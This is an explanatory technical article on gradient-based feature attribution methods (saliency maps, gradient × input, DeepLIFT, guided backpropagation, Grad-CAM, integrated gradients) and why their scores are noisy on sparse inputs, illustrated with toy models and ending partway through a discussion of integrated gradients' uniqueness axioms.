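# Gradient-based attribution methods and why they are noisy on sparse inputs

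## Attribution, gradients and sparse inputs

Feature attribution is a family of techniques that explain a single output of a machine learning model. The user picks one input, such as a photograph, and one output, such as the model's score for "dog". The method returns an attribution, which is a list of scores, one per input feature, meant to measure how much each feature contributed to that output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" Gradient-based methods use calculus to score each feature by how the output changes as that feature changes. They take little computation and work on almost any neural network, but users often find the scores noisy. Sparse inputs, in which most features are zero, add another difficulty because the method has to score hundreds or thousands of absent features.

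Developers use attributions to debug models and to look for spurious cues, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but aren't a reason for it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests using attributions to show doctors which part of a medical image led to a network's recommendation. Scientists go further and treat attributions as evidence about nature. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) describes how biologists apply them to networks that take DNA as input, both to find motifs (short recurring patterns, such as the sites where regulatory proteins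 bind) and to decide which mutations to investigate as causes of disease. A bad attribution can therefore lead a doctor to biopsy the wrong spot or a laboratory to investigate the wrong mutation.

### What a network computes

For attribution, a neural network is a function that takes a list of d numbers, x = (x1, …, xd), and returns a list of scores. Each input number is a feature, such as the brightness of one pixel or the count of one word. A network that classifies small images of handwritten digits might take 784 pixel values and return ten scores, one per digit. Its prediction is the digit with the highest score.

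Inside, the function is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and, except at the last layer, applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. The usual choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A network with one hidden layer is then

f(x) = W2 · ReLU(W1 · x + b1) + b2

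and deeper networks repeat the pattern. Without the ReLUs the whole stack would collapse into one linear function. With them it is linear in pieces. As long as the same ReLUs stay on and the same ones stay off, the network behaves exactly like a linear model, and its coefficients jump when an input crosses into a region where a different set is on.

The last layer of a classifier outputs raw scores called logits, which are usually converted into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Attribution methods mostly work on the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* because the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) give a second reason in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients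 and Saliency Maps*, which is that the probability gradient almost vanishes when the classifier is confident. The gradient of a class probability equals the probability multiplied by the difference between the gradient of that class's logit and the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. When the probability is near one, the average is nearly equal to the gradient of that class's logit, so the difference is close to zero. When the probability is near zero, multiplying by it makes the result close to zero.

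### The gradient with respect to the input

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each variable. Training treats the weights as the variables. It holds the examples fixed, computes how the error would change with each weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. Attribution instead keeps the weights at their trained values and treats the input features as the variables. As in training, backpropagation computes the slopes. It applies the chain rule from the output back to the input and yields all d slopes in one pass. At each ReLU, the slope passes through unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero otherwise.

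Simonyan and colleagues, who brought this technique to deep image classifiers, started from the linear case. If a score is w · x + b, each weight gives the change in the score per unit of change in its feature, so large weights mark influential pixels. A deep network is nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient at that image. The researchers displayed the gradient's absolute values as a picture, which they called a saliency map.

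A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature, which may not be what people want to know when they ask how much the feature contributed. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people assign blame to a cause, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. They therefore define attribution relative to a baseline, an input that represents absence, such as an all-black image. Even with a baseline, the problem has no unique solution. Wang and colleagues point out that a method must divide one prediction into d scores, and infinitely many sets of scores have the correct sum, so every method needs its own assumptions to choose among them. The choice affects how features are ranked. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.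 They also warn against treating the scores as causal. An attribution describes how the model uses its inputs, and reading it as the effect of intervening on what a feature measures requires further assumptions about how the data arose.

A model small enough to check by hand is useful for seeing where the methods part ways:

f(x) = 2x1 − x2 + 0.5x3 + 0.8x4

The input to explain is (1, 0, 0, 0). Feature x1 is active because its value in this input is not zero, and x2, x3 and x4 are empty. The output is 2. The model is linear, so the gradient is its list of weights, (2, −1, 0.5, 0.8). The last three slopes belong to empty features. In the training data, x1, x2 and x3 all varied, but x4 was zero in every example.

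### Where sparse inputs come from

The standard sparse images come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, white on black, each 28 pixels by 28. *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014) reports an average of 150 non-zero pixels per digit, so about four in five pixels are exactly zero. According to *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019), 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in every image, like x4 in the toy model. This sparsity depends partly on the encoding. Developers often subtract the average brightness before training, which makes the black background non-zero, so that a value of zero represents a shade of gray instead.

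Counts are even sparser. A common way to feed a document to a classifier is to count how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs in it, ignoring word order. *Feature extraction*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, gives the example of 10,000 short documents, such as emails, with a joint vocabulary of around 100,000 words. Each document uses between 100 and 1,000 of those words, so at least 99% of every input is zeros. Event counts are similarly sparse, such as the number of times each diagnosis code appears in a patient's record. A zero in these counts is a real observation. An email without the word "invoice" differs from one with it, and a classifier may well have learned to use that difference, so an attribution method should not automatically treat empty features as irrelevant.

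One-hot encoding introduces zeros by representing a category as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With three possible cities, the second becomes (0, 1, 0). DNA has four letters, so each position in a sequence takes four numbers. A sequence of 200 letters, the length Majdandzic and colleagues used for several of their networks, becomes 800 numbers, 600 of them zero. In a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, each position in the text has one 1 and 49,999 zeros. Unlike pixels or counts, one-hot features cannot vary independently, because the entries at each position must sum to 1. Changing a DNA position to C also requires setting the previous letter's entry to 0, and an input with C's entry raised by 0.01 does not correspond to any DNA sequence.

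Board games combine the image grid with the on-off coding. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, represents a chess position as a stack of binary planes, one for each player's pieces of each type. A 1 marks a square where such a piece stands. These twelve planes of 64 squares contain 768 numbers, and at least 736 of them are zero because a game never has more than 32 pieces on the board. The full input, which includes the last eight half-moves, has 119 planes, or 7,616 numbers, according to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021).

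The idea of a small change is also awkward in chess. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) observes that moving a single piece usually alters the nature of the position, so two boards that look alike may have little in common as chess positions. The paper also tried Grad-CAM, a gradient method that works on one of the network's late layers, and found it of limited use. The maps highlighted some pieces that mattered but missed others, though it was hard to believe that the network ignored those. No measurement supports this judgment about what a chess network must be using, but such doubts lead people to look for better tests.

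### Three meanings of "noise"

Complaints about noisy attributions often start with how the maps look. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe maps that highlight pixels which look randomly selected to a human. They add that nobody can tell in advance whether this speckle reflects how the network classifies or something more superficial. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still calls plain gradient maps noisy and visually cluttered. Clean-looking maps can also mislead, because the structure of the input dominates some maps on sparse images, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). It is therefore better to judge noise by three things one can check than by visual impression.

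**Noise across retraining** is the change in attribution scores when the same network is retrained with different random choices. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights, and all of them reached 87.4% to 89.1% accuracy. For each image, they computed the average gradient map and how far the individual copies' maps strayed from it. The ratio of the average to this deviation, a signal-to-noise ratio, averaged about 0.59, so the part that varied between copies was larger than the part they shared. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) sets up a similar comparison for text, with 200 classifiers that differ only in their random seed. It keeps only models of equivalent accuracy and texts on which all of them predict the same label, which is sensible because models that disagree about the answer ought to have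 different explanations. Statistics computed from many maps can be more stable than the maps themselves. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares the maps of several models to locate spurious cues, and most of the resulting correlations stayed highly stable across seeds.

**Noise across nearby inputs** means that attribution scores change when the input changes by an amount too small to matter. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes to the input that people cannot see and that move the attribution elsewhere without changing the predicted label. They found such changes for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. These were deliberate attacks, and a worst-case search is weak evidence about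 ordinary inputs. Smilkov and colleagues instead shifted one image in a random direction, too little for anyone to notice. The gradient with respect to a single pixel varied widely along the way, while the classification stayed correct.

**Noise off the data** means scores on features, or combinations of features, that have no effect on any real example. Real inputs occupy only part of the space of possible inputs, called the data support, and training does not determine how the network behaves outside it. A gradient can still include slopes that lead out of that region. Majdandzic and colleagues identified such slopes as a source of spurious scores in networks that take one-hot encoded DNA sequences.

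An attribution can be noisy in one of these ways but not in another. The toy model has the same gradient everywhere, so it has no noise across nearby inputs. The 0.8 on x4, however, is noise off the data, because x4 is zero in every example and its weight has never affected a real output. It may also be noise across retraining, since the training data don't determine that weight and another run could produce a different one. The 0.8 is still the correct gradient, because the output would rise by 0.8 if x4 rose by one.

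How much each kind matters depends on the purpose of the attribution. A developer debugging one particular network wants faithfulness, meaning that the scores reflect what that network computes. If 30 copies of it give 30 different maps, each map may still be faithful to its own copy. A pathologist may instead want to learn which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumor will respond. Woerl and colleagues describe the classifier in this case as only an auxiliary tool. Anything in the map that depends on the classifier's random starting weights does not help the pathologist understand tumors.

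## Raw gradients and their simplest variants

Researchers used gradients to explain classifiers before deep networks became standard in image recognition. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained each prediction with the gradient of a class probability. In their largest experiment, a model predicted whether a chemical causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. They ranked the substructures by average gradient over 4,512 test molecules and compared the ranking with what chemists already knew. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations ranked near the top, and five known to counteract them had a mean rank of 138. The tenth mutation-causing substructure ranked 81st because very few molecules contained it and too few of those were in the training set. This is an early case of a gradient failing on a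 feature that is nearly always zero. The good results are also averages over thousands of molecules, so they are weaker evidence that the explanation for any single prediction is reliable.

### Computing a saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a deep network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their recipe for a color image has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a logit, usually the highest.
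2. Run backpropagation from that logit to the input. This gives three slopes per pixel, one each for red, green and blue.
3. Take the absolute value of every slope.
4. Keep the largest of the three values at each pixel and display the result as a grayscale picture.

If the slopes at a pixel are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the map shows 0.7. The map drops the sign, so a pixel that would lower the score when brightened looks the same as one that would raise it. On the toy model from the previous section, the saliency map is (2, 1, 0.5, 0.8). The feature x4, which was zero in every training example, ranks above x3, which the model learned to use.

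Baehrens and colleagues differentiated the probability, but most later work differentiates the logit, because the probability's gradient almost vanishes when the classifier is confident. With two classes, the map for a prediction with probability 0.999 would be about 250 times fainter than the map for one with probability 0.5, even if the logits were equally sensitive to the pixels.

Using the logit also has a drawback, because a feature that raises every logit by the same amount gets a score even though it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) suggest subtracting from each of the last layer's weights its average over classes, which removes such scores without changing any prediction.

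### Saturation

A gradient can be zero for a feature that produced the entire output. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 0, the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so the output is 0. The output then rises in step with x until both reach 1. Past that point, the ReLU's input is negative, so it returns 0 and the output stays at 1. At x = 2, only x can be responsible for the output's rise from 0 to 1, but the gradient is 0 because the function is flat there, an effect called saturation.

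Removing features one at a time can fail in the same way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a two-input version, which amounts to 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). When both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero, and setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1. A spam filter could behave like this on an email with two suspicious words, either of which would be enough to flag it.

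Baehrens and colleagues had encountered a related problem at points where the class probability peaks, and proposed using second derivatives there. These can identify which feature matters, but not in which direction. Where the function is completely flat, as f is at x = 2, the second derivatives are also zero.

It is harder to show how much saturation distorts the maps of large networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports that in a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with high gradients lie outside the camera. Either the network uses those pixels or the gradient is a poor measure of importance. When the researchers blanked the areas to the left of the camera and above it, most of the high gradients still fell outside the camera. That makes the second explanation more likely, though the evidence comes from only one photograph.

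### Gradient × input and its equivalents

Gradient × input gives feature i the score

x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

and keeps the sign. Shrikumar and colleagues presented it in 2016 as an estimate of how much of the output would disappear if the feature were set to zero, assuming that the slope stays the same all the way down. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to explain how this differs from the gradient. Suppose capital in ten years equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which is the right answer for someone deciding where to put the next dollar. If the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, however, the first contributed $105,000 and the second only $10,000. Gradient × input gives these amounts,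 and the ranking reverses.

For the toy model, the scores are (2, 0, 0, 0), which add up to the output. The three empty features score zero because their values are zero, whatever their slopes. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes the multiplication as a filter that does not depend on the model, which is a reason for caution when it makes a map look cleaner.

Multiplying the gradient by the input does not fix saturation. In the one-ReLU example, the score is 2 × 0 = 0. Multiplication can also create noise across nearby inputs by turning a small change in input into a large change in score. The simplest form of this noise appears in ReLU(x − 10), an example from Shrikumar et al. (2017). Just below x = 10 the score of x is 0, and just above it the score is slightly more than 10, although the output has barely moved from zero. The bias of −10 accounts for the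 difference, but an attribution map scores only the inputs, so it does not show the bias.

The 2016 paper that introduced DeepLIFT includes an example with one-hot inputs. A network classified 200-letter DNA sequences by whether they contained both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. On a sequence that contained both, gradient × input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT marked both patterns. The researchers had planted the patterns, so they knew the right answer, but one example chosen by a method's inventors is weak evidence about how often the failure occurs.

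DeepLIFT is closer to gradient × input than this contrast suggests. So is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it fed forward. The ε in its common version, ε-LRP, is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that both methods amount to backpropagation with a different factor at each nonlinearity. Let g be the nonlinear function, z its input for the example being explained, and z0 its input when the network receives the baseline. The factors are:

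- the slope g′(z) for gradient × input
- g(z)/z for ε-LRP
- (g(z) − g(z0))/(z − z0) for DeepLIFT with its standard "Rescale" rule

Each method finally multiplies the result by the input or, for DeepLIFT, by the input minus the baseline.

For a ReLU, g(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. ε-LRP therefore equals gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, as long as ε is negligible and the biases are assigned their share of the score. DeepLIFT also returns the same scores in such a network if the baseline is all zeros and there are no biases, because z0 is then zero at every neuron.

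Nielsen and colleagues omit these conditions when they report that DeepLIFT is equivalent to gradient × input. The conditions matter in the saturation example because it contains biases. As x goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so DeepLIFT's factor is ½ instead of 0. DeepLIFT therefore gives x a score of 1, the full rise in the output, while gradient × input and ε-LRP both give 0.

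The methods can differ more with other nonlinearities. The sigmoid equals ½ at z = 0, so the ratio g(z)/z can become very large near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP then concentrated its scores on a few features. All the methods they compared agreed when applied to a very shallow network that classified film reviews, because the network behaved almost linearly and each word contributed independently of the rest.

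### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two other methods change the backward pass to get sharper pictures. Both are for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and record each filter's responses in a grid called a feature map. Many also use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image had triggered a particular neuron. Their deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, sets every other activation in that neuron's layer to zero and works back to the pixels. At each layer it puts values back where max-pooling found its maxima, replaces negative values with zero, and applies the layer's filters in reverse. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy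 and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, then combined the two rules into guided backpropagation. If z is the ReLU's input on the forward pass and R is the signal that reaches it on the backward pass, the rules are:

- **Gradient:** pass R on if z > 0, otherwise pass 0.
- **DeconvNet:** pass R on if R > 0, otherwise pass 0.
- **Guided backpropagation:** pass R on if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise pass 0.

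Springenberg and colleagues note that neither of the modified rules computes a true gradient. Both discard negative signals, so they can miss evidence for a class as well as evidence against it. In the saturation example at x = 0.5, the gradient is 1, but x raises the output by lowering the ReLU's output, so the signal propagated back to the ReLU is −1. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both drop this signal and give x a score of 0.

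The sharper maps also change little with the class being explained. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) computed guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" on a photograph of both animals, and the two maps were nearly identical.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analyzed a small convolutional network with random, untrained weights and proved that, given enough filters, guided backpropagation from any logit approximately returns the input image. For each patch of the image, the method adds up filters. The condition z > 0 keeps only the filters that responded positively to the patch, and R > 0 keeps only those with a positive weight on the way to the logit. Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond positively to a patch lean toward it, so their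 average points along the patch. The sum for each patch therefore resembles the patch, and putting these sums back in place reproduces the image.

In the plain gradient, the weights leading to the logit are negative as often as positive, so the filters cancel out and leave a pattern determined by the random weights. DeconvNet fails to redraw the image in this small network because, without the condition z > 0, it averages filters that point in all directions. Adding max-pooling largely restores the condition, because the pooled maxima mostly come from filters that responded positively, and DeconvNet then redraws the image too.

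The effect requires small filters because a small patch takes fewer random filters to reconstruct. In the experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a better reconstruction than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons.

The proof covers only random networks. For trained ones, Nie and colleagues argue that the reconstruction is partial because trained filters respond to some patches, such as those with edges, and block others. This argument is looser and rests partly on an observed similarity between neurons in VGG-16, a standard image classifier, but the experiments support it. Across 10,000 photographs, the saliency maps for two randomly chosen VGG-16 logits differed far more than the DeconvNet or guided backpropagation maps did. When the researchers imperceptibly altered a picture of a panda so that the network labeled it "busby", a kind of fur hat, the saliency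 map changed markedly, while the other two hardly changed.

When an image is sparse, it is easy to mistake a reconstruction of it for an explanation. Given a handwritten 7 on a black background, a method that redraws its input would produce much the same picture for the answer "1" as for "7", even though the picture looks like a perfect explanation of why the network answered "7".

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues' own method, Grad-CAM, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps still have a spatial layout but tend to respond to object parts instead of edges. Let A_k be the k-th feature map, with Z cells, and y the chosen logit. The method first averages the gradient over each map to get a weight:

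α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k,ij

It then adds up the maps with these weights and removes negative values:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

For VGG-16 the result is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. The averaging smooths out variation between neighboring positions. The map does depend on the class, and on the cat-and-dog photograph the "cat" map covers only the cat.

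When the researchers used the maps to draw boxes around objects, the localization error for the network's top prediction was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for saliency maps on the same network. Maps score well on this benchmark when they fall on the object, so a faithful map of a network that relied on the background would score poorly.

Grad-CAM's maps have low resolution because each cell of the grid covers many pixels, so the method cannot separate a thin pen stroke from the black pixels beside it. Selvaraju and colleagues recover detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map, but that detail comes from a method that partly reconstructs the input image.

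### Cost and empty features

| Method | What it computes | Cost per map | Score of an empty feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Absolute slope of the logit | One backward pass | Can be as high as an active feature's |
| Gradient × input | Slope times input value | One backward pass | Always zero |
| ε-LRP | Shares of the output, passed back by layer | One backward pass | Always zero |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Change from a baseline, passed back by layer | One backward pass, plus a forward pass on the baseline | Zero if the baseline is also zero there |
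| DeconvNet | Backward signal without its negative parts | One backward pass | Can be nonzero |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient without negative signals at the ReLUs | One backward pass | Can be nonzero |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of late feature maps | Part of one backward pass | Shares the score of its region |

Each of these methods also needs a forward pass on the input itself. The number of passes does not grow with the number of features. Occlusion needs more passes as features are added because it removes features one by one and reruns the network each time. For a word-count vector with 100,000 entries, this difference determines whether scoring every feature is practical.

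Compute is therefore little reason to prefer one of these methods over another, but the differences in the last column matter on sparse inputs. In an image classifier, whether a blank pixel gets a nonzero gradient depends partly on the biases. Without biases, a patch of zeros activates no ReLUs in the first layer, so no gradient passes back through them, and a pixel surrounded by enough black has a gradient of zero. With biases, some ReLUs stay active over a blank background, so the saliency map can highlight areas where nothing is drawn.

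## Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, or IG, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over a range of inputs instead of taking it at a single one. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post by the method's inventors on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, shows why this helps. An image classifier gave a photograph of a fireboat the correct label with a probability of 0.999961, yet the gradient × input scores of all the pixels added up to only 0.000046. When the researchers dimmed the photograph step by step to black, the probability was nearly flat above 20% of the original brightness. Almost all of the change in probability occurred among very dark versions of the picture, where the gradients highlighted the boat and its spout of water. Part of the flatness comes from softmax, so the effect might have been milder for the logit.

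### The formula

Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves along that line. The score of feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the feature's average slope along the line, and the factor in front of it is the distance the feature moved. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero. If the baseline is all zeros, every empty feature scores zero, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal on sparse inputs.

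The saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows how integrated gradients differ from a plain gradient. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the line consists of the points x = 2α, with α from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The average slope is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. This equals the rise in the output, whereas gradient × input gives a score of 0.

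The two-input version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), works the same way at (1, 1). Both slopes are 1 for the first half of the line, so each input scores ½. In the spam filter example, IG would split the credit between the two suspicious words.

In a linear model the slopes never change, so the average slope of each feature is its weight and the attribution is

w × (x − x′)

multiplied feature by feature. For the toy model with a baseline of zeros, that gives (2, 0, 0, 0), the same as gradient × input. Adebayo and colleagues print half of the correct value, (x − x′) × w/2, because they integrate wα although the gradient is simply w. With the extra half, the toy model's scores would add up to 1, while its output rises from 0 to 2.

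### Completeness

IG scores add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the input. To derive this, write the output along the line as a function of α alone:

g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′))

By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 equals g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the IG score of each feature, and therefore

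Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues state this for functions that are continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these conditions are too weak. Cantor's staircase, a standard counterexample, rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 at almost every point, so integrating the slope gives 0. Their proof requires f to be differentiable at almost every point of the line and Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved.

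ReLU networks are Lipschitz continuous, but their partial derivatives may still not exist along the integration path. For example, max(x1, x2) has a kink wherever x1 = x2, so it has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software still returns values for them. A program that computes the maximum as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, and sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, attributes the whole output to x2. Such ties arise easily when inputs consist of zeros and ones, because all the active features rise from 0 to 1 at the same rate.

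Completeness makes sums of scores over groups of features meaningful. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that encodes each atom's type as a one-hot vector and predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the output and all other pairs −3%. In a related network, several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbors. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs.

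Completeness is a weak guarantee, because a rule that always attributed the entire change in output to the first feature would also satisfy it.

### The other axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms, properties that any good attribution should have, because they found experiments inconclusive. In every test they could think of, a strange result might come from the attribution method, from the model, or from the unnatural inputs that the test created. Besides completeness, they ask for five properties:

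- **Sensitivity(a):** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. For min(x, 5) at x = 8 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 0 but IG gives 5.
- **Sensitivity(b), or dummy:** A feature that the function does not depend on scores zero, like x2 in f(x1, x2) = 3x1.
- **Implementation invariance:** Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, so it makes no difference whether one computes 2x or x + x.
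- **Linearity:** The scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their scores. If a developer averages the outputs of two networks, the attributions average as well.
- **Symmetry:** Two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. An example is sigmoid(x1 + x2) at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0).

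IG has all five properties. It uses only the gradients of f, which do not depend on how a network computes f. Integration preserves weighted sums, and a slope of zero integrates to zero. Symmetric features with equal starting values and equal final values stay equal along a straight line, so their slopes are equal too. Sensitivity(a) follows from completeness because unchanged features score zero, which leaves the whole difference in output to the one that changed. Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness alone as enough for Sensitivity(a), but Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that this argument fails for methods that can give credit to unchanged features. The first-feature rule is such a method.

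DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that give the same output for every input:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the upper network and (2, −1) for the lower one.

Implementation invariance does not guarantee that attributions stay the same across retraining, because the axiom covers only networks that agree on every possible input. Retrained copies of a classifier may agree on nearly all real images, but if they differ on any input, their gradients can differ too. Similarly, the dummy axiom does not require a score of zero for x4 in the toy model, because the function depends on x4 mathematically, even though its output on real inputs does not.

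### Cost sharing and path methods

Economists had the IG formula long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In a cost-sharing problem, participants each demand some quantity of a service and must divide the total cost, which f gives as a function of their demands. The Aumann–Shapley method, published in 1974, increases all demands together from zero to their full size and charges each participant their demand times the average marginal cost along the way. Sarpong and Commey write out this charge for a general reference point, which gives exactly the IG formula.

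The main alternative is the Shapley–Shubik method. It switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in output, and averages over all possible orders. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares the two methods on the cost function (x1 + x2)³ with demands of 5 and 1, for a total cost of 216. Both marginal costs average 36 along the straight line from zero to these demands, so Aumann–Shapley assigns costs of 180 and 36, in proportion to the demands. Under Shapley–Shubik, the participant with the larger demand adds 125 when going first and 215 when going last, so it pays the average of 170 and the other participant pays 46.

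Sundararajan and Najmi also relate Shapley–Shubik to IG. They divide each feature's move from baseline to input into many small steps, shuffle the steps of all the features into a random order, and apply Shapley–Shubik to the steps. With enough steps, almost every order moves all the features at about the same rate, so the path stays close to the straight line. For a smooth function, the result approaches IG.

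The two methods disagree completely on min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). The straight line passes through the points (α, 3α), where x1 is always the smaller value. The slope is therefore 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, and IG gives (1, 0). Shapley–Shubik has two orders to consider:

- If x1 goes first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0 and then rises to 1 when x2 changes, so x2 gets the credit.
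- If x2 goes first, the output stays at min(0, 3) = 0 and then rises to 1 when x1 changes, so x1 gets the credit.

The average is (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. IG gives x1 all the credit because only a larger x1 would raise the output. But setting x2 to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0, so a feature with an IG score of zero can still be indispensable.

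IG is also noisy across nearby inputs in this example. At (1, 1.01) it gives (1, 0), and at (1.01, 1) it gives (0, 1), although the output is 1 at both points. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLUs or maxima. They cannot occur if the gradient changes gradually. If no slope for feature i exceeds M, the gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, and the feature's range has width r, then the feature's score changes by at most M + rL/2 per unit of distance between inputs.

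Both methods belong to a larger family. A path method follows some route γ(α) from the baseline to the input and gives feature i the score

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (γ(α)) · γ_i′(α) dα

IG is the path method that uses a straight route, and Shapley–Shubik averages over routes that change one feature at a time. Every path method satisfies dummy, linearity, implementation invariance and, by the same argument as before, completeness. The route still affects how the score is divided between features. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the product x1 · x2 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If x1 is the horizontal axis, its score is the area of the unit square below the route, and the score of x2 is the area above. The straight line gives each feature ½, while a route that changes x1 before x2 gives x2 the full score of 1.

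### What makes IG unique

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as Shapley–Shubik, can also preserve symmetry. Both uniqueness claims turned out to need extra conditions.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" bases its claim about path methods on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues observe that Friedman considered only smooth costs that never fall when demand rises, a baseline of zero, and shares that are never negative. Neural networks break these assumptions, since increasing a feature often lowers the output. Friedman also considered only monotone paths, along which no feature reverses direction.

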